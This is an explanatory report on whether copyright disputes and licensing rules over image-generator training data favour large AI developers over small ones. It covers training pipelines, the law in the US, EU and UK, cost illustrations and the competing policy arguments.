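# Whether copyright disputes over training data favour large developers of image generators over small ones

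## How image generators use copyrighted pictures, and who makes them

An image generator is a computer model that makes pictures from a written description or from another picture. Developers train it on a very large number of captioned pictures, many of which they copy from the web without asking the photographers, illustrators and film studios who own them. Owners have sued several developers over this, and governments are still deciding whether such training needs permission.

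The disputes may also affect competition. Some people argue that legal bills, licence fees and lobbying will drive out small developers and leave the market to a few rich firms. Others argue that it is instead free use of copyrighted work that favours the rich firms, or that copyright matters little compared with computing power and the ability to reach hundreds of millions of people. All of these arguments depend on how developers use pictures, what the law allows, and which firms count as small.

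### From web page to finished model

Image generators are trained on pictures paired with captions. Many developers start from a public dataset such as LAION-5B, which contains captions and web links to the pictures, but not the pictures. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (May 2025), the makers of LAION-5B began with about 50 billion pairs and discarded 90 per cent of them, including tiny pictures, duplicates and pictures that did not match their captions. Stability AI, a small developer, told the Office that it trained its model Stable Diffusion on a filtered subset of two billion pairs.

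Developers can also buy training licences from agencies such as Getty Images. A social media company may have its own supply of pictures, because users often grant it a licence over their posts when they sign up. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this licence may extend to training AI models.

The developer then removes duplicates, explicit material and watermarked pictures, and converts the rest to a standard size and format. Many developers also compress each picture with a second neural network, an autoencoder, which turns it into a shorter set of numbers that record features such as shapes and textures. Training often runs on these compressed versions.

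Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, the developer's software adds random noise to a picture and has the model predict that noise, using the picture's caption as a guide. The software compares the prediction with the true noise and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection at many levels of noise. The finished model can then start from pure noise and a new caption and remove noise step by step until a picture remains. Some developers instead train a model to predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word.

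After this main stage, called pre-training, many developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of pictures, such as one illustrator's drawings or photographs of a single pet. Outsiders can fine-tune it too, often cheaply, if the developer publishes the parameters for others to run and adapt (an open-weight model). Other developers keep the parameters to themselves and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Different firms may therefore compile the list of pictures, train the model, fine-tune it and sell the service, and each may make copies.

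### Where the copies arise

Copyright gives an owner control over copying, so each copy in this chain raises a legal question. The question is clearest at the collection stage, when a developer downloads the pictures, moves them between storage systems, converts their formats and saves filtered versions. The U.S. Copyright Office found that these steps clearly involve the owner's right of reproduction. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. Even a dataset made only of links involves copying. LAION, for example, downloaded pictures to sort them and then deleted them, and anyone who trains on its list has to download the pictures again.

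Training adds more copies. Developers usually load the whole dataset onto fast storage, and the software then reads it into memory in batches. The copies in memory are less certain to count under US law, because a copy must last for more than a fleeting moment. An appeals court once held that 1.2 seconds in a buffer was too short. This makes little practical difference, since the developer has already made longer-lasting copies of the same pictures.

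It is harder to say whether the finished model contains copies. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out to the Office that Stable Diffusion's parameters take up about 4 gigabytes, while the pictures it was trained on take up around 80,000. With some two billion pictures, that leaves about two bytes for each, far too little to store them all. But a model can memorise some of them, meaning it can reproduce them almost exactly. When researchers gave a model the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it output a near-identical version of a portrait from its training data. A model is more likely to memorise a picture that appears many times in the collection.

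The Office thinks there is a strong argument that copying a model's parameters also copies the works it has memorised. If courts agree, people who download an open-weight model would face legal risk, as well as the firm that trained it. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, a UK court accepted that a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but found that Getty had not shown that Stability's model contained its pictures. That ruling was under appeal in March 2026.

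### Claims about training and claims about output

Copyright owners bring two kinds of claim, which public debate often confuses. In a training claim, the owner alleges that the developer copied a work while building the model. An illustrator can bring one even if the generator never produces a picture like hers. In an output claim, the owner alleges that the generator produced something too close to a protected work.

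Output claims are especially awkward when they involve cartoon characters. Removing duplicates from a collection only removes identical files, but the same cartoon mouse may appear in thousands of different drawings, with the same ears and face in each. The legal scholar Matthew Sag uses the term "Snoopy problem" for the way a model is more likely to reproduce what copyright protects the more abstract it is. The UK Government says that if a user specifically asks for an artist's work and a service supplies it, each may be liable.

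To guard against copyright claims over a generator's output, a developer can block certain requests, check finished pictures before users see them, or add hidden instructions that steer the model away from named characters. None of these measures works every time, and none protects against a claim over training, because that copying took place before the product existed. Licensing every training picture would protect against a training claim, but it would not by itself excuse a generated picture that closely resembles an unlicensed work, such as one a user had uploaded.

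### The law in three places

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy applies. A developer can therefore choose, to some extent, which country's law applies by choosing where to train.

In the United States, the main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The developer has to prove it, and courts decide case by case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer took, and the effect on the market for the work or its value. Under the first factor, courts give weight to a use that is "transformative", meaning roughly that it does something new with the work and does not substitute for it. The US Copyright Office thinks that training on a large and varied dataset can often be transformative, according to Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited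 Report on Generative AI Training*. Two federal judges ruled in 2025 that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training. However, *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) reports that one judge held that Anthropic's initial downloading of the books was unlawful, which led to a $1.5 billion recovery. The other made clear that he thought such training would generally be illegal and that the plaintiffs had argued their case badly. Both cases concerned text rather than images. By March 2026, owners had reportedly brought more than 70 AI copyright cases in US courts.

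A 2019 European Union directive contains two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, which means copying works in order to analyse them by computer. One lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research. The other lets anyone else, including companies, mine works for any purpose unless the owner has opted out, and for works online the opt-out must be machine-readable. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work. Courts have disagreed about what counts as a valid opt-out. One in Amsterdam pointed to robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website that crawlers should leave alone, while one in Hamburg thought ordinary written language should be enough. There is a more basic disagreement about whether the exceptions cover AI training at all. The EU's AI Act treats them as applying to training, but Rosati (2025), in *Copyright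 Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, argues that mining is only one part of training, that no exception covers the whole process, and that developers will eventually need licences.

The United Kingdom has no general copyright exception for commercial training. Its data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, and training can rarely meet the conditions of its exception for temporary copies. A firm that trains a commercial image generator in the UK therefore needs licences for the protected works it uses. In March 2026 the government dropped its earlier preference for an exception that let rights holders opt out, and left the law unchanged. Large AI firms told the government that they train their models elsewhere, usually in the United States. The government accepts that small firms may find this harder, because they lack the resources to research and comply with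 foreign law. Many British start-ups fine-tune other developers' models instead of training large ones, and those that do this in the UK are subject to UK law.

### What counts as small

Midjourney, which sells image generation by subscription for $10 to $120 a month, is small by headcount but large by revenue. The Information's *He Doesn't Need VC in His Life* put its revenue at over $200 million, with 40 employees and no money from outside investors. Newer figures are higher but less certain. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives $500 million and 131 staff, while Latka, a company-data site, gives the same revenue and about 107 staff. British officials usually class a business with fewer than 250 staff as a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), and all of these headcounts are well below that. A copyright rule that exempted SMEs by headcount alone would therefore exempt Midjourney.

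A developer's size can also be measured by its capital. A firm with almost no sales but a billion dollars from investors could pay lawyers for years, whereas Midjourney has had to fund itself from its revenue, much of which goes on computing power, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney generates $200 million in revenue and adds Web support with v6*. In March 2026 The Information described Midjourney as profitable but under growing pressure from competitors such as Google, and suggested that it might have to accept venture capital.

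This report classes developers as small or large by whether they have other money to pay copyright costs. A small developer here means a firm that trains its own image models and owns no large cloud, search, social or software business, such as Midjourney, Stability AI, Black Forest Labs or Bria. A large developer, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Adobe or OpenAI, can pay for models, lawsuits and licences out of other businesses or very large investment. The division is rough. Midjourney is far better placed than most small developers, and evidence about it may not apply well to a start-up with ten people.

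### Fixed cost and concentration

The economic case that copyright hurts small developers rests mostly on fixed costs, which do not grow with sales. If defending a lawsuit cost $20 million (an invented figure), that would be 0.02 per cent of a year's revenue for a firm that sells $100 billion a year, 10 per cent for one that sells $200 million, and twice the annual revenue of one that sells $10 million.

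Whether licence fees have the same effect depends on the contract. If pictures cost $1 each and a competitive model needs 100 million of them, every developer pays $100 million, however many customers it has. If owners instead charge 5 per cent of sales, the fee is proportional to each firm's sales and doesn't put the small firm at a disadvantage. The form of payment may therefore matter as much as the amount. In the lawsuit example, both firms face the same bill, but owners may prefer to sue developers who can pay, and may ask them for more.

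Whether such costs have left fewer firms in the market can be measured. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of sales, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Four equal firms would score 2,500, and a monopoly 10,000. If a lawsuit closed the smallest firm and its customers spread over the other three in proportion to their size, the index would rise from 3,000 to about 3,580. If they all went to the leader, it would rise to 3,800.

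The index depends on whether market shares are measured by revenue, users or pictures made. These measures can give quite different shares, particularly when a large firm includes image generation in a product that people already pay for or use for free. The index also doesn't identify the cause of a change, and it would rise by the same amount if the fourth firm had closed because its pictures were worse.

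### Four separate claims

The view that copyright disputes favour large developers combines four claims, and some can be true while others are false. The first is that lawsuits fall harder on small developers, which depends on who gets sued, for how much, and who can survive it. The second is that small developers can't get lawful training data, which depends on prices, exclusive deals, and how good a model can be built from pictures that are free to use. The third is that large firms set the rules, through lobbying or through the cases they choose to fight and settle. The fourth is that the market for image generation is concentrating because of copyright. This is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence of both a trend and its cause, and computing costs or distribution could produce the same trend on their own. Lawsuits could hurt small developers badly even if something else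 determines how concentrated the market becomes.

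## The argument that copyright claims protect the largest developers

Some campaigners, legal scholars and investors think that suing AI companies over training data will help the largest technology firms, although it can look like a way for artists to take them on. They argue that if developers need permission to train, only the richest will be able to get it, and that these firms will then face fewer competitors.

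The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argued in February 2025 that a licensing requirement would limit competition to companies that own a large stock of training data or can afford a deal with one that does. It wrote that for the giant firms, expensive deals are "a way to lock in their dominant positions". One of its examples was Getty Images, which asked a court to order the destruction of Stable Diffusion and shortly afterwards launched its own image generator, trained on its own library. In January 2026 the EFF repeated the argument and cited Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up that closed during a copyright suit. Both examples show an owner of copyrighted material suing a possible rival, so they are weaker evidence that copyright helps Google or Microsoft.

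Mike Masnick discussed those firms more directly in December 2023, in Techdirt's *If Creators Suing AI Companies Over Copyright Win*. He expected that if artists won, one or two large collecting societies would sell training licences for everyone's work, keep much of the money for administration and pass on a few pennies to each creator. The licences would still cost a great deal in total because there are so many creators. He argued that Google, Meta and OpenAI could pay this, but smaller companies and developers of open models could not, which would lead to "the further locking-in of the biggest companies".

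Whether only the largest developers could pay for licences depends on the price. At one cent a picture, a licence for the two billion pictures used to train Stable Diffusion would cost $20 million. That would be too much for most start-ups, but probably not for Midjourney, which has revenue of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $1 a picture, the licence would cost $2 billion, and only the largest developers could pay, as Masnick argues.

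### Legal and licensing costs

The argument starts from the fixed costs of a lawsuit, such as lawyers, expert witnesses and handing over documents. A developer in the United States may have to pay all of these costs to benefit from fair use. The legal scholar Kristelia García points out that winning one case may not spare a developer from fighting the next. Google spent about ten years defending its scanning of millions of books, and García thinks a fight of that length would be "a death sentence for a startup".

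Licensing has fixed costs too. Christian Peukert, who studies digital markets, wrote in 2025 that negotiating, auditing and integrating large agreements takes specialised staff and a lot of capital. Developers also have to find the owners. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, note that there is no official register of copyrighted works and their owners. The owners of pictures are especially hard to find because people often repost pictures without the photographer's name.

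Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when Stable Diffusion became popular. Carrier and Slater estimate that dividing the company's entire value among the owners of the training pictures would have given them about 50 cents a picture. They use this to argue that licensing would do little for individual artists, but it also shows how little a small developer could pay. Slater has consulted for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, according to a disclosure in a16z's *AI's data access question*.

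Such costs can fall very unevenly. Suppose one developer has yearly revenue of $20 million and another has $20 billion, and each spends $10 million in a year on defending lawsuits and $50 million on a training licence. The table also shows what happens if copyright owners charge 5 per cent of revenue instead of a flat fee.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 million | $20 billion |
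| Legal defence | $10 million (50%) | $10 million (0.05%) |
| Flat licence fee | $50 million (250%) | $50 million (0.25%) |
| Total with flat fee | $60 million (300%) | $60 million (0.3%) |
| Licence at 5% of revenue | $1 million (5%) | $1 billion (5%) |
| Total with 5% licence | $11 million (55%) | $1.01 billion (5.05%) |

With a flat fee, the small developer's bill is three times its revenue, while the large developer's is a tiny share of its revenue. Even if the fee were spread over a five-year licence, the small developer's yearly bill would equal its revenue. Under the 5 per cent licence, the small developer still spends half its revenue on lawyers, so the change would save it only if the licence also ended the lawsuits. The large developer would pay 20 times as much for its licence as under the flat fee, so it has good reason to prefer the flat fee.

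The same $60 million would be a smaller burden for a more successful small developer. It would be 12 per cent of Midjourney's revenue if the $500 million estimate is right, and 30 per cent if its revenue is still $200 million. That is a heavy cost, but a profitable company might survive it. The fixed-cost argument is strongest for start-ups with few sales.

### Investors and legal risk

A start-up may suffer before anyone sues it, because investors have to consider how much it might owe. US law lets some copyright owners claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and generally range from $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work. At $750 each, damages for two billion pictures would total $1.5 trillion. The law professors Mark Lemley and Jacob Noti-Victor consider such an outcome essentially impossible, because owners generally must have registered a work with the Copyright Office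 before the infringement to claim these damages, and they have registered far fewer works than that. But if owners had registered just one in 10,000 of those pictures, the minimum would still be $150 million, more than most small developers could pay.

In comments to the US Copyright Office, a16z (2023) argued that investors had put billions of dollars into AI on the understanding that US law allowed copying for AI training, and that a change would put future investment at risk. It wrote that a multi-billion-dollar company might be able to afford licences, but start-ups would be "shut out of the development race entirely". It thought any scheme that paid copyright owners more than a negligible amount would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Perault (2026), writing for the same firm in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, extends the argument to complicated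 terms of service and individually negotiated licences. He thinks these would also hurt start-ups most, because large companies are better at dealing with complex rules.

a16z has an obvious financial interest here, since a licensing rule would raise the costs of companies in which it owns shares. It should also know how investors respond to legal risk. But its 2023 comments contain no example of an investment that it or anyone else turned down because of copyright, so they are better evidence of what a16z wants than of how much money small developers have lost.

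### Early and exclusive deals

A large developer can also sign a contract that keeps data from its rivals. Peukert notes that a single exclusive deal lasting several years can make an important collection unavailable to others, and that volume discounts or early access can have a similar effect without an exclusive clause. García adds that start-ups can't match deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and usually can't offer owners benefits such as early access to advanced AI tools.

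Desai and Riedl argue in *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) that a move to compulsory licensing would favour firms that had already collected their data, and they quote a researcher who says it would "pull up the ladder" behind them. They also point out that a rich company can license some works and go to court over others, while a poorer one can't afford to do both. The EFF likewise warns that private licences will "entrench the best-funded and earliest-arriving companies". Carrier and Slater note that Meta and Google also need fewer licences, because their standard terms cover much of what users post to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube.

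Peukert expects these advantages to reinforce one another, because a developer with better data gets more users, whose activity helps it improve its product further. He also expects copyright owners to consolidate, since only the largest can negotiate directly with AI companies. As a remedy, he proposes a licence set by law and open to every developer. Peukert has ties to both sides of the dispute. He has received research support from organisations that include Google, and he belongs to two German collecting societies, VG WORT and GEMA.

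Most of this evidence comes from text. The deals García and Peukert discuss mainly involve newspapers and online forums, and Desai and Riedl leave image generators out of their analysis because the technical and legal issues differ. Peukert also argues that developers constantly need new material because old data loses its value. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, personalised news recommendations lost their advantage after a day and a half without fresh data on each reader's clicks. He accepts that news is an extreme case. Pictures of mountains and horses go out of date much more slowly, so an image developer that missed one year's deals might not fall far behind.

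### Why a large developer might welcome licensing

Large developers might not always oppose a rule that made them pay. Economists have long pointed out that a firm can gain from a cost that hurts its competitors more, a strategy they call raising rivals' costs.

Large AI firms have bought licences from owners who had not sued them, while arguing in court that they need no licence. Lemley and Noti-Victor think the effect on competitors may help to explain this practice, which they call "anticompetitive acquiescence". When courts weigh market harm, the fourth fair use factor, they increasingly count lost licence fees if a market for such licences exists or is developing. Each deal is evidence of a market, so it weakens the fair use defence of every other developer. The early firms trained without paying, while a newcomer would have to pay at the start or risk losing in court.

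Lemley and Noti-Victor give a precedent from music. Streaming services went almost a decade without objecting to a royalty they arguably did not owe, and Congress then made it compulsory for everyone. In the Google Books case, by contrast, a judge rejected a proposed settlement partly because it might harm competition, and Google went on to win on fair use. They want judges to examine settlements for harm to outsiders and to give licensing deals less weight in fair use cases. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the current lawsuits, and both companies would benefit if courts gave licensing deals less weight.

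The two authors accept that the motive is hard to prove. A company may buy a licence to avoid an uncertain lawsuit, and any harm to its competitors may be a side effect. The invented example above suggests that the strategy isn't always profitable. If the large developer agreed to pay a $50 million fee only to get rid of a rival with revenue of $20 million, it would lose money even if it won all the rival's customers. The fee would make sense only if it kept out many small rivals, or one that would otherwise have become much bigger.

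Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors led to similar suspicions. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, wondered whether the company was "pulling up a drawbridge", since few others could afford such a sum, but he offered no evidence of its motive. Luke McDonagh, a law professor at the London School of Economics, said more cautiously in Fortune's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025) that the deal might affect smaller AI companies if it became a precedent for similar claims. The settlement arose from how Anthropic had obtained the books, not from training on them, so a start-up can avoid that particular liability by not downloading pirated copies.

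### What the UK government expects for small firms

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment published in March that covers four possible rules, gives the argument some official support. Parliament had required the government to consider SMEs separately, and they make up about 94 per cent of the AI companies in its sector study.

The UK government's first option was to leave the law alone, which it has done for now. It considers the current law unfavourable to small AI firms because they may be unable to afford a lawsuit or compliance, or to train models abroad as large firms do. The UK AI sector's output still more than doubled in 2024 under the existing rules.

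Under the second option, developers would need licences for all copyrighted training material and would have to disclose more about it. Models trained abroad would have to meet the same standard to be offered in the UK. The government thinks the costs could be prohibitive for SMEs, while the "most capitalised firms" could afford them, which would put domestic start-ups at a disadvantage. Small firms that build on other companies' models might also face higher prices, or lose access if the developers withdrew from the UK. However, the rule would remove the advantage of firms that train abroad, and more disclosure might reduce the cost of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over documents.

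The third option, a broad exception with no opt-out, looks best for small developers. They could train on any work they had lawful access to, without asking its owner. The government expects small developers to gain more than large firms, because small developers are less likely to own a social media platform or to be able to train elsewhere. They would still have to pay for private collections, computing power and energy.

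The fourth option adds an opt-out to the exception, as in the EU, and its effects are harder to predict. Small firms would benefit almost as much as under the broad exception if few owners opted out, but little would change if many did. Developers would also have to detect opt-outs and perhaps check their datasets again before each training run. Multinational companies already do similar work to comply with EU law, so the extra burden would fall mainly on small firms. The government still concludes that this option could be a net benefit to small AI firms.

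The government's assessment acknowledges that it has little evidence. It puts no monetary value on the options and names no preferred one. It cites a survey in which nearly 60 per cent of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches, but says it is unclear whether copyright was the reason. In another survey, around one in three UK AI start-ups were considering moving abroad. More than a quarter gave funding or access to a larger market as a reason, and a little over a tenth mentioned regulation of any kind. The government's conclusions about small firms therefore rest mostly on the same reasoning about fixed costs that the EFF and a16z use. They show that officials find this reasoning plausible, but they don't test it independently.

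### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on copyright owners enforcing a licensing rule against small developers. Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, thinks they mostly would not. Suing a four-person start-up costs about as much as suing a giant, but winning might only bankrupt the start-up. Jing compares these cases with patent lawsuits by companies that own patents but make no products. Research has found that such companies prefer to sue firms with plenty of cash. Jing also notes that the main AI copyright defendants are nearly all well funded, and argues that investors who understand this should worry less about lawsuits.

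This objection is strong for little-known start-ups but weaker for image generation, because Jing's list of defendants includes Stability AI and Midjourney, both small developers in the sense used here. It may not reassure investors much either, because they fund start-ups in the hope that they will become valuable, which is when, by Jing's reasoning, copyright owners would sue. Jing accepts that enforcement could reach smaller firms if collecting societies made it cheap, and regards exclusive deals as a real threat to competition. The objection would be stronger if court records showed that owners had left small image developers alone or had settled with them for sums in proportion to their revenue.

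The argument also assumes that licences will be expensive and charged as a flat fee. Small developers would be at much less of a disadvantage if owners accepted a share of revenue, or if a competitive image generator could be trained on a cheap licensed collection. Pictures may be easier to replace than news archives. The UK government notes that generic images may have little value if developers can get alternatives free. An exclusive licence for a film studio's characters might hurt other developers, but one for photographs of sunsets would hardly affect them.

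The argument also depends on copyright being a large enough cost to affect which developers survive. The UK government estimates that worldwide sales of training data in 2024 came to about 1 per cent of investment in AI, and that staff, hardware and energy cost much more. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of a strict licensing rule, since developers have taken most of their data without paying. But other costs already favour large firms. Copyhype, a blog on copyright law, notes that even unlicensed data is expensive to collect and clean. Neither the EFF nor Carrier and Slater claim that free training would be enough to keep the market competitive, and the EFF also calls for stronger antitrust enforcement. If small image developers lost ground just as quickly in countries that allow free training, copyright would be an unlikely cause.

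Finally, if Google, Meta and OpenAI spend heavily on lobbying for the right to train without licences, they probably don't welcome a licensing rule as a barrier against competitors. Such a rule could still hurt small developers more than large ones.

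## The argument that free use of copyrighted work is what favours large developers

OpenAI and Meta both told the US Copyright Office that they should not have to license all the work they train on. OpenAI said that doing so would be "effectively impossible", and Meta warned of "chaos". Copyright owners think these firms are protecting their own position. They think free training data helps the largest firms most, and that requiring developers to pay for it would make competition fairer.

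Proponents argue that if pictures cost nothing, developers compete on computing power and access to customers, and the largest firms have the most of both. Some of those firms also hold large collections of pictures posted by their own users. A duty to license, they say, would apply to these firms as well as to start-ups. It would also help small developers that already pay for pictures, because competitors could no longer undercut them by training for free.

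The Copyright Alliance, which represents US copyright owners, puts this view most bluntly in *Generative AI Licensing Isn't Just Possible, It's Essential*. The Alliance calls it "absurdly hypocritical" for large technology firms to oppose licensing on behalf of start-ups. Its example is Character.AI, which gave up building its own language model and struck a deal with Google, and it mentions Amazon's similar deals with Adept and Covariant. Most developers were training without paying for data at the time, so free data was evidently not enough to keep these start-ups independent. But that doesn't show that free data caused their trouble, and none of the three was mainly an image developer.

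The charge of hypocrisy also does not apply to everyone who makes the start-up argument. Engine (2023), a non-profit that works with thousands of start-ups, is among the groups that warned the Copyright Office about how a licensing duty would affect competition.

### Computing power and users' photographs

When pictures are free to use, every developer can collect the same ones from the web, so a small firm can't gain an advantage by having better pictures. It has to compete on computing power, staff and customers, where Google or Microsoft can easily outspend it. Free pictures are also worth more to a firm that can afford to train on more of them and offer the model to hundreds of millions of people.

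Craig Peters, the chief executive of Getty Images, adds in *Respecting fair use rules won't prevent AI from curing cancer* (2024) that the large firms can afford to pay, since AI companies spend billions on staff, chips and electricity. Payments for content have been tiny by comparison. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* puts AI firms' commitments to news publishers at $3 billion so far, and cites an estimate of $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Those payments cover only some of the text that the firms use, so a general duty to license would cost more.

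But charging for pictures doesn't give a small developer more computing power. It still has to compete with Google on everything else, and now it has to pay for pictures too. A licensing duty would narrow the gap only if it cost large firms more in proportion to their size, or if good pictures could make up for having fewer chips. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks well-curated collections, such as those of stock photography agencies, are likely to be worth more for training, but a large developer can buy the same collections.

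The photographs that users post to social media are also a problem for the owners' argument. They give the platforms an advantage under any copyright rule, but a bigger one if everyone else has to pay. A start-up that cannot train on the rest of the web for free has to buy a substitute for what Meta gets from its users. The Copyright Office mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel that platforms could license their users' posts in bulk, if the users agreed. A small developer might then end up buying its training pictures from one of its largest competitors.

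### Paying when competitors do not

The owners' argument is stronger for small developers that already pay for licences. Peters compares them with Spotify and Apple Music, which replaced Napster, a music-sharing service that had no licences. He expects licensed image generators to cost "a bit more" than unlicensed ones, and thinks they can still do well if the law stops others from taking the pictures for free. In 2025 he called unlicensed training unfair competition, according to TechSpot's *Getty Images CEO warns it can't afford to fight*. Getty has its own generator, so it would benefit if its competitors had to pay. So would some members of the Copyright Alliance. In comments backing a free market in AI licences, the Copyright Alliance (2025) says that some of its members develop generative AI.

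Suppose two small developers each have 100,000 subscribers and spend $10 million a year on staff and computing (the figures are invented). One also pays $3 million a year to license pictures. It must charge about $10.83 a month to break even, while the other needs only $8.33. If both charge $9, the firm that doesn't license pictures makes $800,000 a year and the one that does loses $2.2 million. If both had to pay for pictures, neither could stay below $10.83 for long.

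This is a real disadvantage for one small firm against another, and a licensing duty would remove it. But a flat fee would still burden a small developer far more than a large one.

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who used to run a music-generation start-up, has become the best-known advocate of licensing from inside the industry. He resigned as vice president of audio at Stability AI in 2023 because the company considered unlicensed training to be fair use. He told a UK Parliament committee that AI companies and copyright owners had made at least 30 "massive deals" before 2025. He said licensing was technically feasible, and that the main obstacle was AI companies' unwillingness to do it. The deals show that licensing is possible, but small developers can't afford deals of that size.

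His evidence about small firms is more relevant. He told the Copyright Office that small teams and companies were already sharing revenue with copyright owners without paying up front. He also founded Fairly Trained, a UK-based non-profit (Publishers Weekly, *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer*) that certifies generative models whose developers used no copyrighted work without a licence.

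Nobody can tell from a generated picture whether the developer paid for its training data. A certificate from Fairly Trained gives customers that information, so a small firm that pays can advertise this and perhaps charge more. Each small firm with a certificate is also an example of one that licensing has not shut out. However, the scheme is voluntary and doesn't raise other firms' costs, and it helps only with customers who care about the source of the pictures or worry about being sued. The Copyright Office also found that most of the certified models were for music, where a few record companies and publishers control much of the material. Certified music start-ups are therefore weak evidence of whether a small image developer could license its training data.

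### The Federal Trade Commission's comment

In October 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, gave copyright owners some support in a comment to the Copyright Office. The FTC argued that training on a creator's work without consent might be an unfair method of competition, which section 5 of the FTC Act forbids, especially if the training reduced the value of the work. It added that conduct might break section 5 even if copyright law allowed it.

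The FTC also worried that large technology firms' computing power and "access to large stores of training data" might give them an incentive to entrench their position unlawfully, in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *FTC Weighs In on Threats to Competition From Artificial Intelligence*. But it saw a similar danger in licensing, because large firms could afford exclusive licences and offer indemnities (promises to pay if a customer is sued) that smaller firms might be unable to match.

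Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, complained that the FTC left AI firms "damned if they do and damned if they don't", since it objected both to training without licences and to buying them. But the two concerns are compatible, because a government could require licences and forbid exclusive ones.

Other critics thought the FTC had gone beyond its role. ITIF's *The FTC is Meddling in AI Creativity* (2024) argues that the agency has no authority over copyright, and that limits beyond existing copyright law would reduce competition. The law professors Samuelson, Sprigman and Sag (2023) also objected to the evidence behind the FTC's comment, which came largely from a roundtable. By their count, 11 of the 12 witnesses were individual creators or represented them, and the other represented open-source programmers who objected to AI training on their code. Nobody who had built AI systems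 spoke. The professors thought a consent requirement would hurt smaller firms more than large ones.

Samuelson and colleagues replied that indemnities would concentrate the market only if courts narrowed fair use. If training is plainly lawful, a promise to cover the legal risk is worth little, and any developer can make it. That may be right in the long run. But while the law is unsettled, a business customer has good reason to prefer a supplier that could pay, whatever the courts decide.

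*Generative AI*, a George Mason Law Review article by Stout, Sperry and Ramakrishnan, criticises the FTC's reasoning about market power. They argue that an exclusive licence gives a large firm an advantage only if smaller firms can't rely on fair use. If they can, a start-up may copy the same material without a licence, and both firms have equal legal access to it. This argument works for pictures on the open web, but not for those a platform or agency keeps behind a login, since fair use doesn't oblige anyone to hand over files. Equal legal access also doesn't remove the differences in computing power and customers.

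The FTC's comment created no new rule, and the agency's leadership has since changed. But the Copyright Office took the comment into account when it considered competition.

### What the Copyright Office concluded

The Copyright Office's report on AI training has a short section called "Competition Among Developers", which begins with the warnings, including Andreessen Horowitz's. R Street, a think tank, thought that only firms that could navigate licensing or already had vast amounts of data could compete. The Office lists similar comments from Anthropic, Samuelson and her colleagues, and several industry groups.

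ASCAP, which licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, took the other side. It said that its licences suited everyone from the largest streaming services to small neighbourhood businesses, and that grants or public money could help small AI developers pay. Newton-Rex proposed his revenue share.

The Office accepted much of the factual claim made by critics of licensing. It wrote that licensing "will always be easier for those with deeper pockets", and that the effect grows with the number of works a developer needs. It also noted that licences may not be a small developer's largest cost, because computing power and other resources cost money too. But it concluded that none of this changes whether a use is fair, and that competition problems are a matter for antitrust law.

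The Office did not agree that free use favours large developers, although in its report it is often more sympathetic to copyright owners than to AI companies. It treated the effect on small firms as a legitimate worry that courts should leave out of fair use decisions. A government choosing a new rule would have no reason to ignore that effect.

The Copyright Office suggests in its recommendations, reproduced in AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025), that smaller developers might prefer to pay a percentage of revenue or profits rather than a large sum up front. It wants the licensing market to develop without government intervention for now. It also warns that uncertainty about fair use may be distorting that market, since some firms buy licences to avoid the risk while others don't. Today's prices may therefore be a poor guide to what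 small developers would pay under a clear duty to license.

The Copyright Office released the report as a "pre-publication version" in May 2025, less than 24 hours before the government dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, according to the law firm Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*. The Office said a final version would follow and it expected no substantive changes. It had not issued one by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025), and the copy on the Office's website carries the pre-publication label. The report does not bind courts, though Manatt expects judges to give it some weight.

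### Would an equal duty have equal effects?

Copyright owners respond to the fixed-cost problem by arguing that licences need not cost everyone the same. The Copyright Alliance says nobody would expect a small start-up to pay what a giant technology company does. A bill in Brazil would make payment depend partly on the developer's size and the effect on competition. Brazil's Senate approved it in December 2024, and the lower house was considering it in March 2025.

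A share of revenue is the simplest way to do this, but it is harder to apply to image generators than to music streaming. Midjourney's revenue comes from subscriptions to an image generator, so 5 per cent of it is easy to work out. A large developer may include image generation in an office suite or give it away with a search engine, and the two sides would have to agree how much of that revenue came from image generation. If they settled on a low figure, the small firm would pay a larger share of its total revenue than the large one.

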